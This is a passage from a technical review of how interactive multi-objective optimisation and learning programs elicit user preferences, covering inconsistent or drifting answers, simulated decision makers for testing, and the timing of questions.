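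Nothing in these answers looks wrong. Asking "B or E?" would reveal the problem, because preferring E implies that w is below 0.375. But no weight makes E the best policy, so nothing prompts the program to include E in a question.

An estimated utility with the wrong form doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. Durand and Gagné tested ten options with two objectives. Under a linear utility with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the best option is (0.78, 0.60). A user who wants the highest second score with a first score of at least 0.5 would prefer (0.54, 0.72), so accepting the linear choice would lower their second score by 0.12. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the linear utility would select the user's preferred option. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would select (0.34, 0.79), which is worth nothing to the user because its first score is below 0.5.

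In their experiments, the user's limit applied to average scores, but one algorithm calculated the utility of each outcome and maximised the average of these utilities. When outcomes were either 0 or 1 on each objective, an outcome had a utility of 1 only if both scores were 1. The chance of this is 0.47 for the option with average scores of (0.78, 0.60) and 0.39 for the one with (0.54, 0.72), so the algorithm settled on the first. Its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of pulls, while an algorithm that applied the same utility formula to the estimated averages avoided this.

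Some users don't have a complete ranking. Drago and colleagues point out that a single utility function requires that the user can compare any two options, an assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned even though their own theory relies on it. If the robot's user can't decide between speed and safety, a program that forces them to pick B or C will record a preference they don't have.

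## Users who err, contradict themselves or change their minds

Even a user who can choose between two options today may choose differently tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, 47 of 52 people changed at least one of these answers.

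A user's answer can fail to match their utility for four reasons, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The table shows how each affects a Bayesian program and one that rules out weights, as minimax regret does.

| Cause | Example | Effect when the program rules out weights | Effect on a Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The user wants B but says C | The true weight is gone for good | Later answers can outweigh the mistake |
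| Systematic bias | The user favours whichever option comes first | The true weight is gone, often without any contradiction | Each answer adds confidence in a wrong weight |
| Preferences formed during the questions | The user says C, sees more policies and settles on B | The first guess binds the user | The posterior mixes early guesses with settled views |
| Real change | The user wants C this year and B next year | The new weight stays excluded | The estimate moves slowly, because old answers still count in full |

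### Slips and close calls

A user with w = 0.5 values B at 7 and C at 6.5. Under the logistic response model with c = 2, they answer "B or C?" correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)) = 0.73

If the program asks three times and accepts the majority, it gets the right answer when the user is right all three times or exactly twice:

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 0.82

Nine repetitions raise this to 0.93. These figures assume that errors are independent. Even then, the benefit of repetition is small, because choosing C gives this user a loss of only 0.5. Two extra questions reduce the expected loss from 0.13 to 0.09.

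This user will also contradict themselves 59% of the time when asked the same question three times, so a contradiction in a close comparison doesn't mean they are careless.

In the kidney study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when almost everybody agreed on which patient to choose, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial comparisons. Inattention would affect both kinds of question, so it can't explain most of the changed answers. People were also less consistent when a model of their own preferences gave the two patients similar scores.

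Making users slow down or confirm their answers probably won't help much. In the larger study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial comparisons, they took a median of 8 seconds over their unusual answers and 6 seconds over their usual ones.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient was better than the other on several features. Policies on a Pareto front always involve such trade-offs, so the robot's user may well be near the upper end of that range. These figures understate inconsistency because they count only departures from each person's more frequent answer, so someone who answered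 six repetitions by tossing a coin would appear 66% consistent on average.

### When asking again makes things worse

Suppose the user with w = 0.5 favours whichever option comes first, as if it were worth an extra point. If the program always lists C first, C seems 0.5 better than B, and the user chooses B, the right answer, only 27% of the time. Repeating the question makes this worse, because the user chooses B only through random variation, which repetition removes. Taking the majority of three answers reduces the chance of getting B to 18%, and of nine answers to 7%.

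The program can fix this by showing each option first equally often. The user picks B 95% of the time when B comes first, so B gets 61% of the answers overall and wins a majority vote if the question is repeated enough times. Both kidney studies also shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features, although their stated aim was to stop people from recognising repeated comparisons.

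Combining two yardsticks reduced anchoring in Sun and colleagues' study of imaginary flats in much the same way.

The other options in a list can also bias a choice, as psychologists have found in many tasks, and swapping doesn't remove this effect. For example, a policy at (7, 5) is worse than B on both scores but faster than C, so including it may make B look more attractive wherever B appears on the screen. A program can avoid this decoy by showing only undominated policies.

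### Preferences that form or change

Campigotto (2010) argues in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making* that once users see what is possible, they may add an objective or change how they weigh the existing ones without noticing. The robot's user might first pick C because they dislike giving up any safety, then regard B as a reasonable compromise after seeing how unsafe A is.

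Keswani and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The people who gave the most consistent answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' eight features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have got tired and started ignoring information, or that they may have worked out what mattered to them. It's impossible to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, and therefore whether the early or the later answers are better.

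Differences between fitted models also exaggerate how much people change. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by generating answers from a fixed rule and fitting a model to each session. In the larger study, models fitted to the generated answers agreed with each other on 89% of all possible comparisons. Models of one person in different sessions agreed on 80%, and models of different people agreed on 73%. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would therefore have arisen without any slip or change of mind, and slips could account for some of the rest.

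For some people, though, old answers became less useful within days. Keswani and colleagues looked separately at the 153 people who were below the median on both the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their models. A model trained on one session became less accurate as these people answered more questions in later sessions, and the decline was significant in three of four tests. The average error rate for this group was also 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. The participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, so the rates may differ for someone choosing how their own parcels are delivered.

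### Living with contradictions

Zintgraf and colleagues let users rearrange their earlier rankings, and kept both the old and the new comparison in the data. A Bayesian program can learn from a contradiction between two answers, because together they suggest that the options are close in value. If the user says "B over C" once and "C over B" once, then with c = 2 the probability of that pair of answers is 0.25 at w = 0.4 (where the options are equally good), 0.20 at w = 0.5 and 0.018 at w = 0.8. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed contradictory comparisons.

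But if the user rearranges the list to correct a mistake, keeping the first answer makes the options look closer than they are. The program could ask whether the user made a mistake or found the choice difficult, and delete the first answer only if it was a mistake.

A program that rules out weights needs a different repair. It can allow up to q of the answers to be wrong:

w·(Pₖ − Rₖ) ≥ −M zₖ for every answer k, with each zₖ equal to 0 or 1
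z₁ + z₂ + … ≤ q

Pₖ and Rₖ are again the preferred and rejected options, and M is a large number. Setting zₖ to 1 switches off answer k.

Suppose the user with w = 0.8, after mistakenly saying "C over B", correctly says "A over D" and "A over B". The three answers imply, in order, that w is below 0.4, above 0.4375 and above 2/3. No weight satisfies all three, but if the program allows one mistake, every weight above 2/3 fits and the program recommends A. The worst-case guarantee also holds again, as long as the user made no more than the q mistakes the program allows.

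Allowing for mistakes requires more questions. With one mistake allowed, the first two answers would have ruled out only the weights between 0.4 and 0.4375. Over 20 answers, a user who is wrong 15% of the time makes more than five mistakes in about 7% of conversations, so even q = 5 is sometimes too low.

In *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) use integer optimisation to handle inconsistent answers. They handle loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, with robust optimisation and conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose the robot's program assigns equal probability to every w from 0.4 to 1. A has the higher expected utility, 7.6 against 7.4 for B. Over the worst quarter of cases, however, A averages only 5.8 and B averages 6.95, so a program that maximises conditional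 value at risk over that quarter recommends B.

Loss aversion can also distort the user's answers. Suppose the user with w = 0.5 counts every loss double. If the robot currently runs C, switching to B gains 3 points of speed, worth 1.5, and loses 2 points of safety, worth 1 but felt as 2, so the user keeps C. If the robot currently runs B, switching to C gains safety worth 1 and loses speed worth 1.5 but felt as 3, so the user keeps B. Taken at face value, the first answer implies that w is below 0.4 and the second that it is above 0.4.

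A program that allows for users weighing losses up to twice as heavily as gains draws weaker conclusions. Keeping C implies only that 3w is at most 4(1 − w), so w is at most 0.571. Keeping B implies that 2(1 − w) is at most 6w, so w is at least 0.25. This interval contains the true weight, and minimax regret recommends B with a worst-case loss of 0.75. Asking the question from both starting points gave both an upper and a lower bound on w, while repeating either version would have given only one of them.

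### Detecting a change of mind

Campigotto developed a method for preference drift, his term for changes in the user's preferences during the search, with Passerini and Battiti. It extends BC-EMO, an evolutionary algorithm that learns a utility function from the user's rankings of a few solutions at a time. After each new batch of answers, the program does the following:

1. It tests how well the existing model predicts the new answers. If accuracy has fallen by more than 0.1, it assumes that the user's preferences have changed.
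2. It multiplies the weight of every older answer by one minus the fall. If accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6, older answers keep 70% of their weight. If accuracy falls by 0.5 or more, it discards them.
3. It replaces the population with random solutions, because the old population is crowded around the user's former favourite.
4. It fits a new model. If accuracy is still below 0.5, it drops all older answers and searches the whole front without preferences until the next batch.

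He tested this on a problem with two objectives and a disconnected Pareto front, using a simulated user whose utility function changed four times. The original algorithm stayed near the user's earlier favourites and ended up more than 35% from the best solution. A version that used only the latest batch was more than 30% off for a long stretch but recovered completely after the last change. With ten solutions per batch, the full method mostly stayed within 10%. After the last change, it got within 1% in two batches.

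The threshold of 0.1 is low for a user who also makes mistakes. If a user's answers match the model 85% of the time and nothing changes, accuracy on a batch of ten independent answers will still fall more than 0.1 below the previous batch's about 17% of the time. The program would then needlessly discount good answers and restart its search. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss gradual changes.

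Repeated questions can help here if the program chooses them well. With c = 2, a user with w = 0.5 gives the same answer to "B or C?" twice only 61% of the time, so the program learns little from a changed answer. A user with w = 0.8 should repeat their answer 96% of the time, so a program that estimates w at 0.8 should treat a changed answer as a warning that the user has changed or that its estimate was wrong. This test will not detect a constant bias, which produces the same wrong answer each time.

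The program can also ask the user directly whether their preferences have changed. In *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues combine automatic detection with questions about what kind of change has occurred, reasoning that the user usually knows. Their system classifies things rather than choosing policies, and Campigotto's users may not notice that their preferences have changed. But a question such as "Has safety become more important to you?" takes little effort compared with restarting a search. The answer could also help the program choose a remedy. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when the variation is random.

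### Agents that follow changing weights

Detecting a change in a user's preferences is useful only if the agent can adapt to it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes adapting as an open problem, because methods with fixed weights or a fixed set of objectives fail when priorities shift during use. It suggests inferring new weights from a few corrections by the people affected.

An agent that takes the weights as an input can respond quickly when they change. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that played a game for about a minute. For the first half, the weights favoured dropping pieces quickly and making combinations. They then switched entirely to rotating pieces, and the agent's behaviour followed after a small delay, with no further training. This was a single run, and in other tests some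 objectives responded to their weights much better than others. In Snake, one objective moved in the wrong direction.

The agent in that demonstration received the new weights. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on changing weights likewise assumes that somebody knows or designs them. *BECON* (2026) considers a harder problem, where the weights and a limit on costs can both change over time and the agent may observe them only partly. The agent has to choose actions using its recent history. The robot could face this problem if its user stopped answering questions but began cancelling deliveries on wet days.

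### Is there a stable utility to find?

Zintgraf and colleagues' noise model assumes that every user has true utilities, even if the user can't access them directly. The kidney studies partly support this assumption, since people rarely changed their minds about clear-cut cases and changed them more often when two patients scored about the same.

On one view, some preferences don't exist until the user has to answer a question about them. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who prioritizes equal treatment one day and the number of patients treated the next, although nothing relevant has changed. They say we wouldn't know which policy the doctor really prefers, if either. Close comparisons can't settle whether a preference already exists, because a person with a slight preference and very noisy answers responds almost the same way as a person with no preference. There is better evidence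 for stable preferences between very different options than for a utility function that ranks every option.

Jansen and colleagues let users leave some options unranked, and call a set of preferences consistent if at least one utility function fits all of them. They base decisions on the whole set of functions that fit, and show that under certain conditions this is enough to find the best choice. A user's answers can be consistent by this definition even if no linear weights fit them. Preferring B to C, C to A and A to B is inconsistent because no utility function can fit a cycle.

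Even when the user has no stable utility, the program can guarantee a limit on the loss over the range in which their preferences move. If the robot user's w varies between 0.42 and 0.6 from day to day, B is the best of the four policies every day, so it doesn't matter which weight is the real one. If w varies between 0.3 and 0.5, B and C each lose up to 0.5 on their worst day. The program can't choose between them by asking more about today's preference. The user has to decide whether the robot should switch policies whenever their priorities shift, or keep one policy and accept the loss.

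## Testing with simulated users

Tests with real people can't easily show whether a program copes with slips, biases and changes of mind, because nobody knows which policy a person would truly have liked best. Researchers therefore often use simulated users, whose utility loss they can calculate exactly. They can also repeat the test as often as they like and ask thousands of questions without tiring anyone. In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) tested more than 100,000 combinations of settings 40 times each. Each run required nine rankings, so a person taking one minute per ranking would need nearly 70 years of continuous work to complete them all.

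At most 14 of the 48 experiments surveyed in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) tested a method with an independent person. The survey counted 30 experiments with people, 15 with utility functions and 3 with more elaborate artificial decision makers. But 16 of the 30 demonstrated a single method, and in those the researchers running them played the user themselves. Only four of the 48 involved experts in the problem. The survey also included some older comparisons that used people, because most of the recent experiments did not.

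### What goes into a simulated user

The choice of utility function determines which policy counts as the right answer. Suppose three simulated users all have a weight of 0.45 on speed and 0.55 on safety. The first has linear utility. The second has a Tchebycheff utility, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, here (10, 9), so lower is better:

max(0.45 × (10 − speed), 0.55 × (9 − safety))

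The third has an S-shaped, or sigmoid, utility, which changes most around a threshold on each objective. It is the weighted sum of

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (score − threshold)))

with a threshold of 4 for speed and 7 for safety.

| Policy | Linear (higher is better) | Tchebycheff (lower is better) | S-shaped (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 5.60 | 3.85 | 0.45 |
| B (8, 6) | 6.90 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
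| C (5, 8) | 6.65 | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| D (1, 9) | 5.40 | 4.05 | 0.54 |
| E (6.5, 6.9) | 6.72 | 1.58 | 0.69 |

With the same weights, the three users prefer policies B, E and C, respectively. Their utilities are on different scales, so averaging their losses is meaningless. If B is chosen, the Tchebycheff user loses 0.075 in utility and the S-shaped user loses 0.37. These losses are 3% and 85% of the utility gap between each user's best and worst policies.

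Zintgraf and colleagues gave their simulated users random curves that were either sums of several sigmoids, which rise in steps, or the polynomial (cx − 1)³, with c between 1 and 5. When c is 5, raising a score from 0 to 0.6 out of 1 gives the user only 14% of the possible value, so most of the value comes from scores above 0.6.

Simulated users can also be given noise, so that they sometimes choose the worse policy. Zintgraf and colleagues used two noise levels. When two policies' utilities differ by 0.05, the user chooses wrongly 36% of the time at the higher level and almost never at the lower one. Other kinds of answer need other assumptions. To simulate a user who sorts policies into groups, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and admit that this was somewhat arbitrary because researchers don't agree on how people form groups.

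A simulated user can also change its mind. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues did this by mixing pairs of scores before the user sees them:

new speed = (1 − γ) × speed + γ × safety
new safety = (1 − γ) × safety + γ × speed

For a robot user who cares only about speed, this is the same as lowering w from 1 to 1 − γ. The user's favourite policy is still A when γ is 0.25, but becomes B at 0.5 and D at 1. A program that ignored the change at 0.25 would still recommend the right policy, so a drift test needs changes large enough to change the user's favourite.

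In the same study, the simulated users cared about only two of up to 20 objectives, and the program had to find out which. Dropping the irrelevant ones improved the final result by 20% for Tchebycheff users but by more than 70% for quadratic users, whose utility adds up the squares of the weighted shortfalls. Part of this difference comes from the squaring, since reducing every shortfall by 20% would improve the Tchebycheff score by 20% and the quadratic score by 36%.

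Finally, the researcher has to limit the number of questions, because a simulated user can keep answering indefinitely. In 27 of the survey's experiments, the search ended when the user was satisfied, but none of those used a simulated user. Limits can also favour one method over another. Quadt and colleagues gave two of their methods five comparisons per round on problems with five objectives. The third method, DT-EMOA, needs rankings, so its user ranked six candidates, which was counted as five comparisons between neighbours. But six candidates can be ordered in 720 ways, and sorting them can take ten comparisons. DT-EMOA therefore received up to twice as much information for the same nominal number of questions.

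### Stewart's users and machine decision makers

Some of these ideas go back to Stewart, whose 1996, 1999 and 2005 papers covered additive value functions (which add up a separate value for each objective), methods based on aspiration levels, and the effect of cognitive biases on goal programming. He also considered "unmodeled criteria", which matter to the user but are missing from the program's model. For example, the robot's user might care about noise when the program models only speed and safety.

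Quadt and colleagues used a utility function that Stewart based on psychological studies. Its settings produce four types of user:

- Type 1 readily accepts trade-offs.
- Type 2 accepts trade-offs but strongly dislikes scores below a sharp threshold.
- Type 3 accepts few trade-offs and finds a wide range of scores below a high reference level similarly bad.
- Type 4 also accepts few trade-offs, and its high reference level is a sharp threshold.

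López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, proposed simulated users with deliberate imperfections, based on earlier models of bias and inconsistency, and used them to study an existing interactive algorithm. According to the survey, the algorithm was BC-EMO, which Campigotto had adapted to changing preferences by 2010, and the test covered eight problems with five or seven objectives. The simulated user ranked solutions in three rounds, and the results were averages over ten runs.

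Most tests still used simple utility functions, so in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms* (2021), Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles tested two leading algorithms on a simulated user with a sigmoid utility function. The function was based on models from behavioural economics that reproduce several human behaviours. Neither algorithm consistently found the solution this user liked best on well-known benchmarks. The benchmark problems had only two or three objectives, so a large number of objectives doesn't explain the failure.

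Showing that the realistic utility was the cause would require the same algorithm to succeed with a simple user on the same problems. Quadt and colleagues made this kind of comparison but reported ranks rather than distances from the best solution. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), based on the average utility of its final population.

| Simulated user | New tree method | PBO-R-NSGA-III | DT-EMOA |
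|---|---|---|---|
| Tchebycheff | 2.17 | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| Stewart type 1 | 2.32 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Stewart type 2 | 2.42 | 1.91 | 1.68 |
| Stewart type 3 | 2.26 | 1.36 | 2.38 |
| Stewart type 4 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 2.21 |

DT-EMOA was the best of the three for Tchebycheff users but the worst for type 3, so testing only Tchebycheff users would have given a misleading result. DT-EMOA learns from differences between scores and so assumes that a given gain is worth the same whatever the starting score. For the S-shaped robot user, raising speed from 2 to 5 adds 0.86 to its value before weighting, while raising it from 5 to 8 adds only 0.12.

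The results also depend on the measure. The new tree method came first and DT-EMOA last for all five kinds of user when the methods were compared by the best candidate in the final population.

### Users who name targets

Reference-point methods are harder to test this way, because a utility function can rank outcomes but doesn't determine which scores a simulated user should request. Of the survey's 48 experiments, 18 used reference points, and none of those 18 used a utility function. Some artificial decision makers instead have a fixed goal. One kind combines core preferences that never change with others that depend on the current situation. Another makes requests within a cone around a known favourite and narrows the cone over time to imitate learning.

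Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *An Artificial Decision Maker for Comparing Reference Point Based Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, built one with no goal set in advance. It works as follows:

1. It gives all the competing algorithms the same random reference point and the same computing budget.
2. It pools their solutions, removes the dominated ones and divides the rest into sectors.
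3. In the learning phase, it places each new reference point in the sector with the fewest solutions, like a person exploring the options.
4. In the decision phase, it switches to the sector with the most solutions and makes increasingly ambitious requests there.

Each algorithm is scored after every round on how well its solutions cover the area around the request. The main tests used 28 problems with three to nine objectives, with four rounds in the learning phase and three in the decision phase.

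This simulated user has no favourite policy, so the test measures how well an algorithm responds to requests, but not whether a user ends up with the right policy. The user's final requests concern whatever region the algorithms covered most densely. If every algorithm covered the region around B poorly, the user would never settle there. Adding another algorithm to the test could also change what the user asks for. The simulation also leaves out biases such as anchoring.

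### When the user and the learner share assumptions

A simulated user needs a rule for answering questions. The easiest choice is the response model that the learner already assumes, but then the test can't show what happens when that model is wrong. For example, Zintgraf and colleagues' learner uses the probit model, and their simulated user follows it exactly, with new errors every time it ranks a list.

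Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a user with w = 0.5 has B and C next to each other on the list for nine rounds. B is worth 0.5 more than C, so the user puts them in the right order 76% of the time. The simulated user's nine judgements are independent, so the majority is right 96% of the time.

A person would probably leave the list alone after the first answer. If a simulated user does the same and is equally accurate the first time, all nine answers are copies of the first, so the majority is still right only 76% of the time. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to B being better by 0.5 and C being better by 0.5. If it counts each copy as a new answer, by the ninth round it will calculate odds of about 32,000 to 1 that the user's order is correct, when the odds are really about 3 to 1.

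The error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because both users are wrong equally often on a first question. This may be one reason ranking beat pairwise queries in Zintgraf and colleagues' simulations but not with their crowd workers.

A simulated user can also share a method's assumptions about the shape of the utility function. Quadt and colleagues left several methods out of their comparison because those methods can't handle inconsistent answers and work only if the assumed utility function matches the user's. That is a sensible reason to exclude them, but it also means that a good result for such a method with a matching user is little evidence of how it would perform with other users. Quadt and colleagues also found all three of their own methods fairly robust to normally distributed errors, but their new method's response model assumes errors of that kind.

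The simplest remedy is to include simulated users that the learner isn't designed for. IEM, an interactive algorithm from 2003, fits a weighted sum to the user's answers, but it was tested on users with Tchebycheff utility functions as well as linear ones.

### Learned users and language models

Researchers have recently tried to avoid hand-written formulas. Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, propose a simulated user based on machine learning and a framework that uses it to compare interactive methods. In their second report, *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers*, they make the user's behaviour partly random and test it on four benchmark and four engineering problems. A learned user doesn't have to follow any standard formula,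 but it can be only as realistic as the answers it learned from, so the circularity remains if those answers come from a Tchebycheff formula.

Language models can simulate users who write messages. ParetoChat's simulated user could look up utilities, so a formula still determined its preferences and the language model put them into words. In Cao and colleagues' test with hotel and beer reviews, language models served as both the user and the interpreter. If the two models phrase things similarly, the interpreter may interpret the simulated user's messages more accurately than it would a person's.

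Jovine and colleagues' LISTEN study comes closer to testing whether simulated users behave like real ones, because it compared a language model's choices with people's. The results suggest that a language model can pick plausible favourites from a person's written description, but not that it can reproduce that person's hesitation, mistakes or changes of mind.

A direct test would compare the model's answers with those of the person it imitates, on questions that person has answered several times. In the kidney study, people gave their own usual answer to controversial comparisons only 86% to 88% of the time. A model that matched the usual answers at that rate would predict them about as well as the person's own answers on a given day. Matching them every time would make the model too consistent to simulate a real user.

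### A test that luck won't pass

Testing many methods on a few users makes it easy to pick a lucky winner. Suppose each method's loss varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over ten users then has a standard error of about 3 points. If a researcher tries 20 equally good methods on ten users each, the best will look about 6 points better than average by chance alone. The following protocol guards against this, and against users who suit one method too well:

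1. Before testing anything, draw 200 users, 40 each from five groups: linear, Tchebycheff, Stewart types 2 and 3, and users who care about an objective the program doesn't know about. Draw a separate set of users for tuning the methods.
2. Have every user answer in four ways: with independent errors, with errors that persist when the question is repeated, with a bias towards the first option, and with one change of preferences large enough to change their favourite. Use the same overall error rate for the first three, so that only the pattern of errors differs.
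3. Give every method the same training budget and the same limit on questions, counting a ranking of six as ten comparisons. Record what it recommends after 5, 10, 20 and 40 comparisons.
4. Include a program that asks nothing and assumes equal weights, one that asks random questions, and one that knows the true utility. In the robot's case, the first would always recommend B, which is right for 27% of linear users if every w is equally likely.
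5. Measure each loss as a share of the gap between that user's best and worst policy. Report the median and the average of the worst tenth, separately for each group of users and each way of answering.
6. Compare methods user by user, then test the winner again on 200 new users.
7. Ask about 20 people to choose between the recommendations of the two best methods without knowing which is which, and repeat the question a week later.

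In Shavarani and colleagues' 2024 study, a version of the program that learned from rankings and dropped irrelevant objectives did slightly better than one that optimised the true utility directly, probably because it explored more widely. The results of a program that knows the true utility are therefore not a strict upper limit.

If the per-user differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of 0.7 points with 200 users, compared with 3.2 with ten. A real difference of 2 points should therefore be visible with 200 users. The breakdown in step 5 is just as important, because if a method leads only when users answer according to the response model it assumes, its lead may be due to that match.

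## Whether to ask during learning or afterwards

A program can question the user after it has learned a set of policies, throughout learning, or in blocks between batches of training. These schedules differ in how much training they need, how often they interrupt the user, and how useful the early answers are.

### What each schedule costs

A simple way to prepare for any user with linear utility is to train one policy for every combination of weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1. With k objectives, that makes (k + 9)! / (10! (k − 1)!) policies. In the table, each training run takes an hour. The last column uses Shao and colleagues' formula, k log₂(k/ε), with ε = 0.01 and constants left out.

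| Objectives | Weight vectors | Training time on one machine | Fewest answers that can single out one vector | Answers by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 286 | 12 days | 9 | 35 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 125 days | 12 | 55 |

Even 55 answers take only about nine minutes at ten seconds each, so with six objectives almost the whole cost is training.

A program can learn the set in fewer runs by choosing carefully which weights to train at. The delivery robot has only four policies worth finding. A program that trains only at the weights where two known policies tie finds all four, and confirms that there are no others, in seven runs instead of 11. When it used the user's answers to rule out weights during learning, it needed four runs for the user with w = 0.5. A single network that takes the weights as an input also shares much of the training across different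 weights.

Asking questions during learning saves less training when many users share one set of policies. Suppose a program trains one policy after each answer and keeps nothing from one user to the next. With two objectives, it needs 15 runs for one user, more than the 11 for the full grid. With four objectives, it needs fewer runs than the grid for up to eight users, and with six objectives, for up to 54 users.

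Here is the comparison for one user with four objectives, 35 answers and seven machines.

| Schedule | Training runs | Hours of training | Times the user is interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions after learning | 286 | 41 | 1 |
| One question after each run | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Seven questions after every seven runs | 35 | 5 | 5 |

The user spends about six minutes answering questions, whether the program asks after every run or after each block of runs. Asking after every run leaves six machines idle, because the program needs each answer to choose the next weights. Asking after each block lets the machines work in parallel.

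The table doesn't include the utility the user loses during training. That loss is zero in a simulator, but on real streets it grows if the program postpones its questions, just as regret grew when GUTS used longer cool-downs.

### What early answers are worth

The second table assumes that 35 answers are enough on every schedule, which makes the schedules that ask early look better than they should. The user who preferred C to the half-trained B, at (6, 5), showed only that w is below 0.75, so all four finished policies are still possible favourites. Comparing C with the finished B would have eliminated two of them.

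Users asked early may also answer before they know what is attainable. Waiting for the full set of solutions avoids this, but so does showing users a rough range first and refining it afterwards.

### Alternating between experiments and questions

The Instagram study never tested its two models in a full interactive search. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, ran such searches for slow experiments, such as trials of a website on live users. Their program works as follows:

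1. It tests a batch of designs and fits a Gaussian process that predicts the outcomes of untested ones.
2. It asks the user to compare pairs of outcomes in one uninterrupted session, and fits a second Gaussian process to the answers.
3. It picks the next batch of designs by their expected improvement on the best design so far, averaged over the uncertainty in both models.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3. At the end, the user chooses from all the outcomes obtained.

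The questions can show outcomes that no experiment has yet produced, so the user never waits for one to finish. To keep them realistic, the program draws one possible version of the outcome function from its first model before each question, and considers only outcomes that this version could achieve. It then asks about the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(V, V′) = E[max(u(V), u(V′))]

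Huber and colleagues' two-option menus use the same quantity. When the posterior is normal, it equals

m′ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s)

where m′ is the estimated utility of V′, Δ is the estimated lead of V over V′, s is the standard deviation of that lead, and φ is the standard normal density. Suppose one pair has estimated utilities of 7 and 6.8 with s = 0.5, and another has 7 and 6.5 with s = 2. The first scores 7.12 and the second 7.57. The program asks about the second pair, because its weaker option has a better chance of turning out to be excellent.

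As in Viappiani and Boutilier's result, this pair is also the best question if the user makes no mistakes and the program knows which outcomes are achievable. Lin and colleagues prove that if the user perceives each utility with a normal error of standard deviation λ, asking about this pair is worth at most 0.43λ less than asking an error-free user the best question.

The main tests used four design problems with three to nine outcomes and a simulated user who was wrong 10% of the time. The error rate came from pilot studies at Meta, where data scientists and engineers took an average of 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison. After a first batch of 16 or 32 designs, the simulated user answered 25 questions in each of three sessions, and each session was followed by a batch of 8 or 16 designs. On all four problems, this method found better designs than a search for the whole Pareto front, and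 only a search that was given the true utility did better. The scoring favoured the search for the whole front, because it counted the best design each method had tested and so assumed that the user could find that design without answering any questions.

For a learning agent, the designs would be weights and each experiment would be a training run. The program could ask the user about the predicted scores (8, 6) before training B. If no policy reached those scores, the answer would still be valid evidence about w, but it might concern a choice the user would never face.

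### Comparisons of schedules

Lin and colleagues also tried asking all 75 questions in one session after the first batch. The final utility did not differ significantly from that of three sessions of 25, so a single session could spare the user two interruptions. However, each condition had only 30 runs, which may be too few to detect a small difference. The single session also came before the last three batches, so the result doesn't show that the questions could wait until the end. A rival method limited to questions about designs already tested did gain a lot from several sessions, probably because few good designs were available for its first session.

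*When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda and Branke, 2023) is the most direct test of asking during learning against asking at the end. Every program could take 30 actions in total, each either testing a design or asking a question. On three small problems with two objectives, averaged over 200 runs, asking at regular intervals was only slightly better than asking everything at the end when both schedules used random pairs of undominated designs. Choosing the pairs by value of information made a larger difference than the schedule did. However, the simulated users never made mistakes, and the program assumed the right form of utility.

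In *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2022) had the user choose once from a predicted Pareto front, as in their earlier paper, but varied when this happened during a search of 100 evaluations. On all four test problems, a broad range of times gave significantly better results than letting the user choose at the end. On one problem, asking too early was substantially worse than waiting. When the program instead received the user's exact weights, the earliest time was best, so the harm from asking too early came from showing the user a poor prediction of the front.

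The benefit of asking early also depended on the evaluation budget. With 20 evaluations, asking early hardly helped, because the predicted front was too rough. With 200, the benefit was small because the final set was already good. On the problem where early questions did harm, asking after 80 of 100 evaluations worked almost as well as asking at the end of 200. But when the program assumed a Tchebycheff utility and the user's was linear, asking before the end was not significantly better than waiting on two of the four problems, whatever the timing. A program that allowed for both forms benefited on all four, though the benefit was smaller.

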